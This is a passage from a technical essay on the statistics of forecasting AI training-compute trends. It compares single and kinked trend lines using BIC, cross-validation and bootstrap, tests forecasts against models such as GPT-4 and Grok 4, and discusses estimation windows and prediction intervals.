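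Epoch AI found the same sensitivity in 2024. It estimates that frontier growth after a slowdown around 2018 was 3.3 times a year with the two systems and 4.2 times without them, and says the two "single-handedly warp" the trend. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that developers had at first been scaling up from experiments that were small for the available hardware, and that growth slowed once runs above about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

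Epoch AI leaves the two systems out because most of their compute was used to simulate games to generate training data, which is unusual in machine learning. That is a reason to exclude them from a forecast of language models, but a poor reason to exclude them from a forecast of the largest training run of any kind, because a company willing to spend far above the trend on an unusual project could set the next record.

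## Whether separate lines describe the past better

Two lines always fit the past at least as well as one, because using the same line for both periods would give the same residuals. Least squares then adjusts each line to its own period, which lowers the sum of squared residuals (SSR) even if all the models scatter randomly around a single trend. A break is worth including only if the SSR falls by more than noise would explain.

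### Penalties, folds and resamples

The usual correction is the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) gives its general form as −2·ln(L) + k·ln(n), where L is the highest likelihood the model can give the data, k is the number of estimated parameters and n is the number of data points. With normal errors of constant variance, this becomes, up to a constant,

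BIC = n·ln(SSR/n) + k·ln(n)

A lower score is better. An extra parameter improves the score only if it lowers the first term by more than ln(n), which is 2.3 for 10 models and 5.8 for 333.

For the ten invented models with a kink after year 5, one line has an SSR of 0.964 and two parameters, so its BIC is 10·ln(0.0964) + 2·ln(10) = −18.8. Two lines have an SSR of 0.14 and five parameters (two intercepts, two slopes and the break date), so their BIC is 10·ln(0.014) + 5·ln(10) = −31.2, which is better by 12.4 points. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, treats a difference below 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

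Choosing the size of the penalty means judging how readily to believe in breaks. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online discussion of how quickly AI models are becoming able to do longer tasks, one participant used BIC to compare one line with two. Another called this arbitrary, saying it only builds in prior beliefs about whether the trend has a break.

Ten-fold cross-validation doesn't require counting parameters, because a line that has fitted noise predicts poorly for the models left out of the fit. To check how far a result depends on a few data points, analysts use the bootstrap, repeating the comparison on random resamples and counting how often the fit with a break still has the lower BIC.

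### The 2024 comparison

Epoch AI applied all three methods to training compute from 2010 to May 2024, using 1,000 bootstrap samples. It compared a single line with three alternatives. A kink changes the slope, a discontinuity changes the slope and the level, and hyperbolic growth keeps speeding up until the curve becomes vertical at a finite date. For the kink and the discontinuity, Epoch AI searched for the break date with the lowest BIC, leaving at least ten models on each side.

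Its tables label the kink a "discrete acceleration" even when it is a slowdown. The last three columns of the table below refer to the kink.

| Sample | BIC, one line | BIC, kink | BIC, discontinuity | BIC, hyperbolic | Resamples in which the kink beats one line | Date | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 1351.9 | 1358.1 | 1361.3 | 1354.5 | 42% | Dec 2018 | 5.6× |
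| Frontier models (running top ten) | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 276.1 | 100% | Jan 2018 | 3.3× |
| Frontier, without the two AlphaGo systems | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 261.6 | 100% | Jan 2018 | 4.2× |
| Notable language models, from June 2017 | 682.7 | 693.2 | 694.8 | 693.3 | 23% | Sep 2019 | 6.5× |
| Running top ten language models | 151.2 | 136.3 | 135.7 | 169.9 | 98% | Jun 2020 | 5.0× |
| Google DeepMind's top models | 186.2 | 160.1 | 152.5 | 193.9 | 100% | Jan 2018 | 3.5× |

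For notable models, one line has the lowest BIC, but the margin is not robust. The cross-validation errors are almost identical, at 3.27 for one line, 3.27 for a kink, 3.28 for a discontinuity and 3.24 for hyperbolic growth. The data also barely constrain the growth rate after the kink. Its bootstrap interval runs from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year, because in some resamples the break falls in late 2023 and only a few models determine the slope after it.

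Growth at the frontier clearly slowed, with or without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted a single line to frontier models from 2018 onwards and found growth of 4.2 times a year, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 3.7 to 4.6. The kinked fit without the two AlphaGo systems gives the same rate after the kink. The two analyses share most of their data, so their agreement mainly shows that the slope does not depend on forcing the later line to meet the earlier one.

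According to the article's text, the best fit with the AlphaGo systems included is a kink, with growth slowing to 3.3 times a year. But in the article's table, a discontinuity fits better. Its BIC is 6.3 points lower than the kink's and its cross-validation error is slightly lower. With it, recent growth is 4.4 times a year. The kinked line is continuous, so it has to pass near the two very high points of 2017, which makes it flatter afterward. When the fit allows the level to drop after 2017, recent growth is about the same with or without the AlphaGo systems.

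Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink fits only 1.7 points better than the discontinuity, which gives growth of 4.8 times a year. The data support a break much more firmly than any particular growth rate after it.

For the top language models, the kink and the discontinuity are practically tied too. The kink gives growth of 5.0 times a year after mid-2020, and the discontinuity gives 6.7. Hyperbolic growth fits poorly in both frontier groups because it can only bend upwards and the frontier bent downwards.

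The choice of ten makes little difference to the frontier result. For every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, the fit with a discontinuity had the lower BIC in all the resamples, by 38 to 53 points. These 16 samples share most of their models, so their results are far from independent.

### How many parameters a kink costs

The result for notable models depends on how many parameters one counts for a kink. A kink adds two, the change in slope and its date, but the published p-values imply that Epoch AI counted three.

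The calculation needs only the improvement in fit, G = n·ln(SSR₁/SSR₂), where n is the number of data points and SSR₁ and SSR₂ are the sums of squared residuals for the line and the alternative. If the alternative adds q parameters, its BIC minus the line's is q·ln(n) − G. The ordinary p-value is the chance that a chi-squared variable with q degrees of freedom exceeds G.

For notable models, n is 333 and the kink's BIC is 6.23 higher than the line's. With q = 3, G is 3 × 5.81 − 6.23 = 11.2 and the p-value is 0.0107, which matches the published value. With q = 2, G would be 5.4 and the p-value 0.07. The same calculation gives one extra parameter for hyperbolic growth and four for the discontinuity, which adds only three (slope, level and date).

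Counting the kink as two parameters instead of three would cut the difference from 6.2 points to 0.4. On Lohn's scale, that would change the result from strong evidence for a single line to no evidence either way. The kink lowers the SSR by 3.3%, but offsetting the penalty would take a drop of 3.4% with two parameters or 5.1% with three.

The higher count is still defensible, because a break date chosen by searching the data gives a model more freedom to fit noise than an ordinary coefficient does. *A Selective Review on Information Criteria in Multiple Change Point Detection* reports simulations in which ordinary BIC finds too many breaks. The US National Cancer Institute's *Data Dependent Selection (DDS)* reports that ordinary BIC also finds too many kinks in kinked lines, which the institute's Joinpoint software fits to cancer trends. BIC3, a version with a larger penalty, performed about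 as well as a permutation test. Its formula, given in *The workforce trends of physician assistants in Iowa (1995-2015)*, counts three parameters per kink, as Epoch AI's figures do.

The National Cancer Institute's *Weighted BIC (WBIC)* describes a compromise that counts a kink as between two and three parameters. The count is two plus the share of the squared residuals that the kink removes, so larger changes count for more. For notable models this share is only 0.03, so the compromise favours a single line by 0.6 points. None of these rules favours a kink, but only the harshest favours a single line by a meaningful margin.

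The lack of a clear break among notable models is therefore weak evidence that their growth was steady, because a slowdown as large as the frontier's could easily go undetected among them. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink lowers the frontier's average squared residual by about 0.16. The same reduction among notable models would be about 5% of their much larger scatter, enough to offset a penalty for two parameters but not for three.

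The parameter count hardly matters for the frontier itself. Counting two parameters instead of three would raise the kink's lead by about 4.5 points, from 37.9 to 42.4 with AlphaGo and from 20.9 to 25.5 without it.

The published p-value of 0.02 for hyperbolic growth in notable language models appears to be wrong. It would make hyperbolic growth a significantly better fit than a straight line, but the BIC values imply that it fits worse. Reversing the sign of G reproduces the 0.02, so the test probably did not account for the direction of the difference.

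### Where BIC and cross-validation disagree

For Google DeepMind's top models, defined as those among the company's ten largest at release, a kink improves BIC by 26 points over a single line, and a discontinuity improves it by 34. But cross-validation error is lowest for the single line, at 1.37, compared with 1.42 for the kink and 1.50 for the discontinuity. Epoch AI therefore kept the single line. It had been looking for a recent acceleration that might explain Gemini Ultra, but found that whether growth sped up or slowed down depended on the details of the statistical model.

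The p-values and BIC differences also give estimates of how many models each sample contains and how much a kink lowers the SSR. These estimates can be compared with the published cross-validation errors.

| Sample | Models (implied) | Change in SSR with a kink | Change in cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 333 (published) | −3% | 0% |
| Frontier models | About 91 | −43% | −15% |
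| Frontier, without AlphaGo | About 96 | −30% | −4% |
| Notable language models | About 171 | −3% | +2% |
| Top ten language models | About 60 | −36% | −18% |
| Google DeepMind's top models | About 57 | −49% | +4% |

Cross-validation supports a break most strongly among the top ten language models. For the frontier without AlphaGo, a break lowers the error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and a discontinuity does slightly worse than one line, at 0.54. Epoch AI accepts the frontier break but rejects DeepMind's, which has the larger BIC difference. The two decisions depend on very small differences in cross-validation error.

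Ordinary overfitting can't easily explain why the improvement shrinks so much. With random folds, a kink fitted to 91 models should keep most of a 43% improvement, since two or three extra parameters would raise the error on held-out models by only a few per cent at that sample size. The folds may instead have been consecutive blocks of dates, which some standard software uses unless the analyst asks for shuffling. A kinked line would then have to be extrapolated to the earliest and latest models, which would magnify errors in its two slopes. Epoch AI doesn't explain in its appendix how it formed the folds.

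If the folds are random, the test measures interpolation, because nearly every omitted model has neighbours on both sides in time. Even if the folds are consecutive blocks, only the last of the ten requires a forecast. A hindcast, such as Epoch AI's check of its growth rates against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, tests forecasting in a way that neither kind of fold does.

### What the bootstrap percentages mean

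The 42% for notable models is not the probability that the kink is real. Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014), in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples*, warn against choosing trend models this way. A resample contains the noise in the original data plus the noise from resampling, and a more flexible trend model can fit some of both. About 37% of the original machine-learning models are missing from a typical resample, replaced by copies of others, and BIC counts each copy as new evidence.

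This bias appears in Epoch AI's results. In the actual data on notable models, the discontinuity's BIC is 9.5 points worse than one line's. The bootstrap interval for that difference runs from 13.1 points better to 9.0 points worse, so the original result lies outside it, on the side that favours one line.

For the frontier, resampling biases G upward by about q points on average, or three for a kink, which is far less than a lead of 21 or 38 points. The 100% figures therefore show that the break isn't due to just a few models, though they can't show whether models released close together are independent.

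### Testing for a break at an unknown date

Like the Chow test, the ordinary chi-squared test needs a break date chosen in advance. Epoch AI searched for the best date, so its p-values don't have their usual meaning. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, explains that the usual theory fails because the break date exists only if there is a break. If the data follow a single line, there is no true date for the estimate to approach.

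Andrews's test calculates the break statistic at every date except those near either end of the data, where a handful of observations could produce a huge value. It then compares the largest statistic with critical values designed for such a maximum. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998.

Andrews's 2003 correction to *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* reports that his critical values for eight changing coefficients (a trend line has only two) were too low, so a test with a nominal 5% error rate would wrongly reject a stable model 8.4% of the time. *Rbreak* (2026), on a software package for estimating breaks, notes that analysts who repeatedly split a dataset with such tests generally have to simulate new critical values for each split.

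Simulation also suits compute trends, whose dates are unevenly spaced. The analyst fits one line, generates many artificial datasets around it at the real publication dates, and searches each for its best break. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which the best break improves the fit at least as much as it does in the real data. A permutation test works similarly, but creates the artificial datasets by shuffling the real residuals.

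For notable models, the p-value changes by more than a factor of ten depending on the reference distribution. A G of 11.2 gives a p-value of 0.0008 if the date was known in advance and only the slope changes, 0.004 if the date counts as one ordinary parameter, and 0.011 with Epoch AI's count of three. All three would normally count as significant, but one line has the lower BIC. With three degrees of freedom, G must exceed 7.8 to be significant at the 5% level, while BIC with 333 models favors separate lines only if G exceeds 17.4.

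### Dependent samples

In December 2023, Lohn had already found a slowdown among the largest models, also using Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI places this slowdown at around 2017. Lohn included only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and a kinked line had a BIC 32 points better than a straight one. Using the Akaike Information Criterion, which adds a fixed penalty of 2 per parameter, he puts the chance that the straight line is better at one in fifty million.

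Those odds hold only if each model is independent evidence, which the selection rule makes unlikely. Once AlphaGo Zero held the record, a later model entered the sample only if it used at least a tenth as much compute. So one system could raise the trend in 2017 and exclude many smaller models afterwards. Lohn also acknowledges that compute for all models may have grown more smoothly, and says a proper test would need a dataset representative of all models.

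A running top ten has a similar problem. Its entry rule excludes models far below the trend, so the errors can't be normally distributed, and whether a model qualifies depends on the models before it. Removing the two AlphaGo systems raises the implied sample size from about 91 to about 96, so about seven other models must have qualified once those two were gone.

Dependence between errors can produce false breaks. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026), a paper on electricity demand, examines errors with long memory, whose correlation fades very slowly over time. With such errors, the probability that BIC selects a break approaches 100% as the sample grows, even when there is no true break. Long, slow swings in the errors look like shifts, and the improvement in fit from treating them as breaks grows faster than BIC's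 logarithmic penalty. Nobody has shown that compute residuals have such long memory, but some dependence between them is plausible.

We can roughly allow for this by treating the 96 models as a smaller number of independent ones. Without AlphaGo, G for the frontier kink is about 34.6. If the 96 models contained as much information as 48 independent ones, G would halve and the kink's lead would fall from 20.9 points to about 5.7. If they contained only as much as 32, the lead would be about 1 point. The frontier slowdown after 2018 is therefore likely, but much less certain than a result of 100% suggests.

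The evidence for a change of slope around 2010 is much stronger. The 2024 comparison doesn't cover this change, because its data start in 2010, but the published fits to the 117 models in the 2022 dataset allow a rough calculation. Using the estimated scatter and approximate dates, the average squared residual is about 3.2 around one line and 1.7 around separate lines before and after 2010. Two lines with a searched break date add three parameters, so their lead is 117·ln(3.2/1.7) − 3·ln(117), or about 60 points. If the 117 models were equivalent to only 39 independent ones, the lead would still be about 14 points.

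## Whether separate lines forecast better

The compute trend for frontier models scores better on BIC with a kink around 2018, but a line that fits past data well can still forecast badly. A forecaster who suspects a break can fit a line only to the models released after it. This avoids bias from an outdated slope but leaves few points for estimating the new one. Fitting all the data gives a precise estimate of a slope that may no longer apply.

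### What a short window costs

For evenly spaced dates, the standard error of a fitted slope is

SE(b) = σ·√(12 / (n·T²))

Here σ is the scatter in OOM, n is the number of models and T is the length of the window in years. If models appear at a constant rate, halving the window makes the slope 2.8 times as uncertain, because it halves both n and T.

The running top ten without the AlphaGo systems has a scatter of roughly 0.7 OOM, assuming base-10 logarithms. With that scatter, the estimated growth rate has a standard error of 0.03 OOM a year for fifty models over ten years, and 0.38 for ten models over two years. Over the shorter window, true growth of 4 times a year could easily be estimated as 1.7 or 10 times a year.

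To see when the short window is still worth using, suppose that five models appear each year and that the slope changed two years ago, without a jump, after eight years at the old rate. The aim is to forecast two years ahead. The line through the last two years then has a standard error of 1.17 OOM at the forecast date. The line through all ten years has a standard error of only 0.26, but it has barely adjusted to the new slope. It therefore misses by another 3.07 times Δ, the change in slope. The two errors are equal when

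(3.07·Δ)² + 0.26² = 1.17²

This gives a Δ of 0.37 OOM a year. The short window wins only if annual growth changed by more than a factor of 2.3. The threshold falls quickly as more models appear:

| Years since the break | Models since the break | Change in slope above which the short window wins (OOM/year) | As a factor in annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
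| 3 | 15 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.16 | 1.4 |

The thresholds are proportional to the scatter, so they would be about two and a half times as high for a sample of the same size with as much scatter as all notable models.

Compute growth changed by about 0.5 OOM a year around 2010, enough for a separate line to forecast better than the old one within two years on these assumptions. The frontier slowdown around 2018 was smaller, at about 0.2 OOM a year. Epoch AI puts frontier growth at 6.9 times a year up to June 2020 and 4.2 times a year after 2018. A separate line would have needed about three years of new data to forecast better than the old one, even if the forecaster had known the date of the break.

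### Keeping some of the old data

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that the best estimation window often starts before the break. They split the expected squared forecast error into unavoidable future noise, squared bias, and error in the estimated coefficients. Each older observation adds to the bias but, if the old data are no noisier than the new, reduces the estimation error. Using more of the old data therefore makes sense when the break is small, the noise increased at the break, or few observations have followed it.

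In the example above, with a Δ of 0.37, both extreme windows have a typical error of 1.17 OOM. Adding one or two years from before the break to the short window cuts the error to about 0.8 OOM. The case for using older data is weaker at the 2010 break in compute, because the models before 2010 were probably noisier than those after it.

The best window depends on the date and size of the break, and forecasters have to estimate both. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated each of several kinds of break 5,000 times. When a break came after observation 25 of 100, a standard method dated it to observation 16 on average if the break was small and to 24 if it was large. Using such estimates to calculate the ideal amount of old data to keep generally gave slightly worse forecasts than dropping all the data before the estimated break.

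For a small break, the most accurate feasible methods averaged forecasts made from many windows, without estimating the break's date. For a large break, estimating the date first worked better. If there was no break, averaging over windows with equal weights increased the squared error by only two or three per cent.

Averaging also works well in the compute example. Weighting nine windows equally, from the last two years to the last ten, gives a typical error of 0.84 OOM. This is almost as low as the error from the best single window, and the forecaster doesn't need to know when the break happened. The average beats both the two-year and the ten-year window if the slope changes by between about 0.13 and 0.55 OOM a year, a range that includes the changes of 2010 and 2018. If the slope never changed, averaging raises the error from 0.26 to 0.39 OOM.

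Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, work out the theory for a random walk with drift, a series whose growth in each period is an average rate plus noise. The noise permanently shifts the level of the series. To forecast the next period's growth, the forecaster averages the growth in a recent window. The expected squared error, in units of the noise variance, is

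1 + [λ(w − b) / w]² + 1 / (T·w)

In this formula, T is the number of periods, w is the share of periods in the window, and b is the share that came after the break. λ is the change in the average growth rate divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The middle term is zero when the window starts after the break. With 100 periods and a break ten periods ago, the error is 1.01 + 0.81λ² using all the data and 1.10 using only the last ten periods. Using all the data therefore gives a smaller error unless the growth rate changed by more than a third of the noise's standard deviation.

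In the same setting, averaging over windows increases the error by about 0.01, relative to using all the data, if there was no break, and lowers it by about 0.3 if the rate changed by one standard deviation. Pesaran and Pick also simulated forecasters who estimate the break date and drop the earlier data. Averaging was more accurate than this method for breaks of up to 0.75 standard deviations, but less accurate for breaks of one standard deviation. On weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures, averaging had the lowest error overall, though many of the differences weren't statistically significant.

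A related method keeps every observation but gives each period its own weight. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) report in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* that this lowers squared error in simulations.

These econometric results mostly concern forecasts one step ahead. Compute forecasts often extend several years, and the forecast error caused by a badly estimated recent slope grows with each year.

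### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Epoch AI checked its growth rates by extending the trend from GPT-3 (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The table adds forecasts at other published rates and at the rate of a single line since 1952. The slope of that line, about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, is a rough reconstruction from the fits of Sevilla and colleagues.

| Growth rate from | Growth per year | GPT-4, March 2023 (estimate: 2 × 10^25) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (estimate: 5 × 10^25) |
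|---|---|---|---|
| One line since 1952 | 1.9× | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2× | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI's summary for recent years, low end | 4× | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI's summary for recent years, high end | 5× | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9× | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling | 11.5× | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |

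The forecasts that assume growth of 4 and 5 times a year fall on either side of the estimate for GPT-4. However, Epoch AI fitted those rates to data up to May 2024, which include both of the models being forecast.

The two rates from data up to June 2020 make a fairer test. Their forecasts for GPT-4 differ by a factor of almost nine, and the estimate for GPT-4 falls between them. Epoch AI accepts that a forecaster in 2020 would have been much less certain, but considers the range reasonably consistent with both models.

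The single line fitted to data since 1952 is about 11 times too low for GPT-4 and 17 times too low for Gemini Ultra. It would do slightly worse if its data ended in 2020, because it would miss two years of fast growth. Giving the years after 2010 their own line clearly improves the forecast, but fitting only the fastest part of that era does not. OpenAI's 2012–2018 trend is about 14 times too high for GPT-4 and more than 30 times too high for Gemini Ultra.

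### Changing the first year of the data

Those rates come from different datasets and kinds of models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the time window. A better comparison uses the list of models behind Epoch AI's estimate that compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010.

The list also changes the trend for the late 2010s, because it puts AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20, so neither is an outlier any more. On these figures, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas Lyzhov's 2021 comparison put the ratio at 1.5. The compute record would have grown 47-fold between GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016, and GPT-3. This is growth of about 2.9 times a year, which is slow but no longer a stall.

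The next table uses only the models on this list, up to and including GPT-3, that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out. Each row fits a least-squares line starting in a different year, then projects forward from GPT-3 at that line's slope.

| Data from | Models | Growth per year | Forecast for GPT-4 | Forecast for Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 67 | 5.7× | 4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
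| 2012 | 57 | 5.4× | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2014 | 44 | 4.6× | 2 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| 2016 | 30 | 3.9× | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2018 | 18 | 8.9× | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^26 |

The window that starts at the supposed break gives the worst forecasts, about 7 times too high for GPT-4 and 14 times too high for Gemini Ultra. In this window, growth also appears to speed up after 2018, which is the wrong direction. The standard error of the slope is 0.22 OOM a year, so growth of anywhere from 5 to 15 times a year is within one standard error. Leaving out GPT-3, which strongly influences this line, only lowers growth to 6.8 times a year, still the fastest in the table.

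The windows from 2014 and 2016 forecast best, but nobody in 2020 could have known that they would. Averaging the five slopes gives growth of 5.5 times a year, and the resulting forecasts are within a factor of 2.5 of both estimates.

By June 2022 the post-2018 window had 44 models, and its growth rate had fallen from 8.9 to 4.2 times a year. The rate since 2010 had moved much less, from 5.7 to 5.1. Extending both slopes from Google's PaLM, the largest model on the list at that point, gives another set of forecasts:

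| Target | Since 2018 (4.2×) | Since 2010 (5.1×) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |

The longer window gives the better forecast in all three comparisons, though the shorter one is never off by much more than a factor of two. The comparisons are far from independent because they all start from PaLM.

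These tests also use some hindsight. The compute figures are today's estimates, and some models are on the list only because of citations they collected later. A forecaster in 2020 would have had different estimates, including much higher ones for AlphaGo.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a cleaner test of the growth rates Epoch AI published in 2024, because it came out after the data ended. Starting from GPT-4's training compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the post-2018 frontier rate of 4.2 times a year predicts 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025. The single-line rate for 2010–2024, 5.3 times a year, predicts 9.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at 5.0 × 10^26, so the recent-era line is closer this time.

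A test with one target and one starting point is weak evidence. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 "speculative" (uncertain by a factor of 31 either way), while the two forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.7. Starting from Gemini Ultra instead lowers the forecasts to 4.9 × 10^26 and 7.1 × 10^26 and narrows the gap between them.

The choice of which model to forecast matters even more. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of what the slower line implies for that date. GPT-5 doesn't refute either line, because both are for the largest training run, but using them to forecast OpenAI's next flagship would have been a mistake.

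Judged by timing instead, both lines from GPT-4 were ten months to a year early. They pass 10^26 FLOP in the spring of 2024, but the first model above that level in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. By July, though, the slower line's compute forecast was almost exactly right. Frontier compute rises in steps, so the measured error depends on whether the test date falls just before or just after one.

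### The current rate and a possible next break

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models (the running top five), or a doubling every 5.2 months. Another Epoch AI page gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for this trend. The interval includes both the 4.2 and the 5.3 from 2024, so the newer estimate doesn't show which line was better.

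Recent data may not soon show whether separate lines forecast better, because Epoch AI's table of leading models has no compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026.

The next change of slope could come from a limit on the length of training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, training runs will reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

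If compute is growing by a factor of 5 a year and training time stops contributing its factor of 1.4, growth falls to a factor of about 3.6 a year. Under the assumptions used earlier, a forecaster fitting a short window would need more than four years of data to benefit from this change of 0.15 OOM a year. A forecaster who believes the argument should therefore lower the slope in advance instead of waiting to fit a new line. Epoch AI notes that developers could make up for the loss by using more chips, in which case the slope might not change.

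### Parameters

The line for the newest era forecast parameter counts badly. Villalobos and colleagues found growth of 0.9 OOM a year for 2018–2022, and the largest models in their data had about 2 × 10^12 parameters. Four more years at that rate gives 8 × 10^15 in 2026. Starting instead from their 2018 figure of 3 × 10^7 lowers the forecast to about 5 × 10^14.

Models with published sizes are far smaller than either forecast. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max of September 2025, for example, has about 10^12 parameters in total, so the two forecasts are about 8,000 and 500 times too high. Even if the largest undisclosed models of 2026 had 10^13 parameters, the higher forecast would still be 800 times too high.

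The other lines from the same paper do much better. The table extends each one from the largest model in its group in 2022.

| Line | Growth (OOM/year) | Largest model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models, 2018–2022 | 0.9 | 8 × 10^15 |
| All models, 1952–2018 | 0.1 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Below 20 billion parameters, 2018–2022 | 0.5 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Above 70 billion parameters, 2018–2022 | 0 | 2 × 10^12 |

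The flat line for the largest models was weak evidence that their growth had stopped, but it forecast far better than the steep line through all the models.

Model sizes had begun to fall within a year of the end of the data. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and says the trend after GPT-3 pointed to nearly 10 trillion by the end of 2024. He estimates that GPT-4o has only about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

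These estimates are indirect and rely on speed and price, because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used a model of the cost of running such systems on Nvidia's H200 chips to estimate that GPT-4o is about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though he says the figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

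Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so it could keep growing while model sizes fell. Erdil gives several reasons why developers put more of the growth into tokens. Research published in 2022 found that earlier models had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Demand surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made running costs more important, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Models that write out long chains of reasoning need to generate tokens quickly, which also favours small models. Developers also began to generate training data with other models, which uses compute without adding parameters.

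Erdil expected sizes to rise again, giving an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. He gave about a 60% chance that frontier sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Tenfold in three years is 0.33 OOM a year, little more than a third of the 2018–2022 rate.

Averaging the slopes before and after 2018 would have helped only a little, because the mean of 0.5 OOM a year still leads to 2 × 10^14 parameters in 2026. Pesaran and Timmermann assume in their results that there is no further break after the last observation. They point out that early data can be more useful than recent data when coefficients return towards old values after several breaks. Parameter growth rose from 0.1 OOM a year to 0.9, then briefly turned negative at the frontier.

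## How wide a forecast should be, and for which models

A forecast from a trend line can miss because the line is in the wrong place, because a single model falls far from it, or because the trend breaks again. Published intervals often cover only one of these errors. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models grows by a factor of 4 to 6 a year, which is an interval for the slope. Over two years, it allows for 16-fold to 36-fold growth, but it doesn't include the scatter of single models around the trend. GPT-5, for instance, used about a tenth of the compute that the trend implied.

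### The prediction interval

The standard interval for a new model at date t₀ is

ŷ ± t*·σ·√(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / S)

Here ŷ is the line's value at that date, n is the number of models, t̄ is their average date and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's date and t̄. The multiplier t* comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.7 for a 90% interval, or more in small samples.

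| Term | Uncertainty it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | How far a single model falls from the line |
| 1/n | The height of the line |
| (t₀ − t̄)² / S | The slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast |
| No term | A future break |

Without the 1, the formula gives the interval for the line itself, which is much narrower. The next table compares the two intervals for forecasts two years past the end of the data, assuming evenly spread dates and a σ of 0.7 OOM for the frontier.

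| Sample | σ (OOM) | 90% interval for the line | 90% interval for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 notable models over 6.1 years | 1.35 | factor of 6 either way | factor of 240 |
| 50 frontier models over 10 years | 0.7 | factor of 2.7 | factor of 18 |
| 10 frontier models over 2 years | 0.7 | factor of 150 | factor of 350 |

Scatter makes up about 90% of the variance in a forecast for a single notable model, so more data would hardly narrow it. For the ten frontier models, almost three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty in the fitted trend line, so more data would narrow the forecast a great deal.

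### Scatter taken from the wrong models

The formula assumes that the future model comes from a population with the same σ as past models. If σ is estimated from the whole history, the interval will be too wide for a quiet era and too narrow for a noisy one. The table shows how often a nominal 90% interval would contain the real value, ignoring errors in the trend line.

| σ taken from | Applied to | Interval used | Correct interval | True coverage |
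|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2016, two lines pooled (1.3) | Notable models, 2010–2016 (1.07) | factor of 140 | factor of 58 | 96% |
| 1952–2016, two lines pooled (1.3) | Notable models, 1952–2009 (1.53) | factor of 140 | factor of 330 | 84% |
| One line since 1952 (1.8) | Notable models since 2010 (1.25) | factor of 910 | factor of 110 | 98% |
| Notable models, 2016–2022 (1.35) | Frontier models (0.7) | factor of 170 | factor of 14 | 99.8% |
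| Frontier models (0.7) | Notable models, 2016–2022 (1.35) | factor of 14 | factor of 170 | 61% |

Pooling the eras causes modest errors if each era has its own trend line. Fitting a single line to the data since 1952 causes larger errors, because part of its σ of 1.8 comes from missing the bend around 2010 rather than from scatter. The largest errors come from confusing notable models with frontier models.

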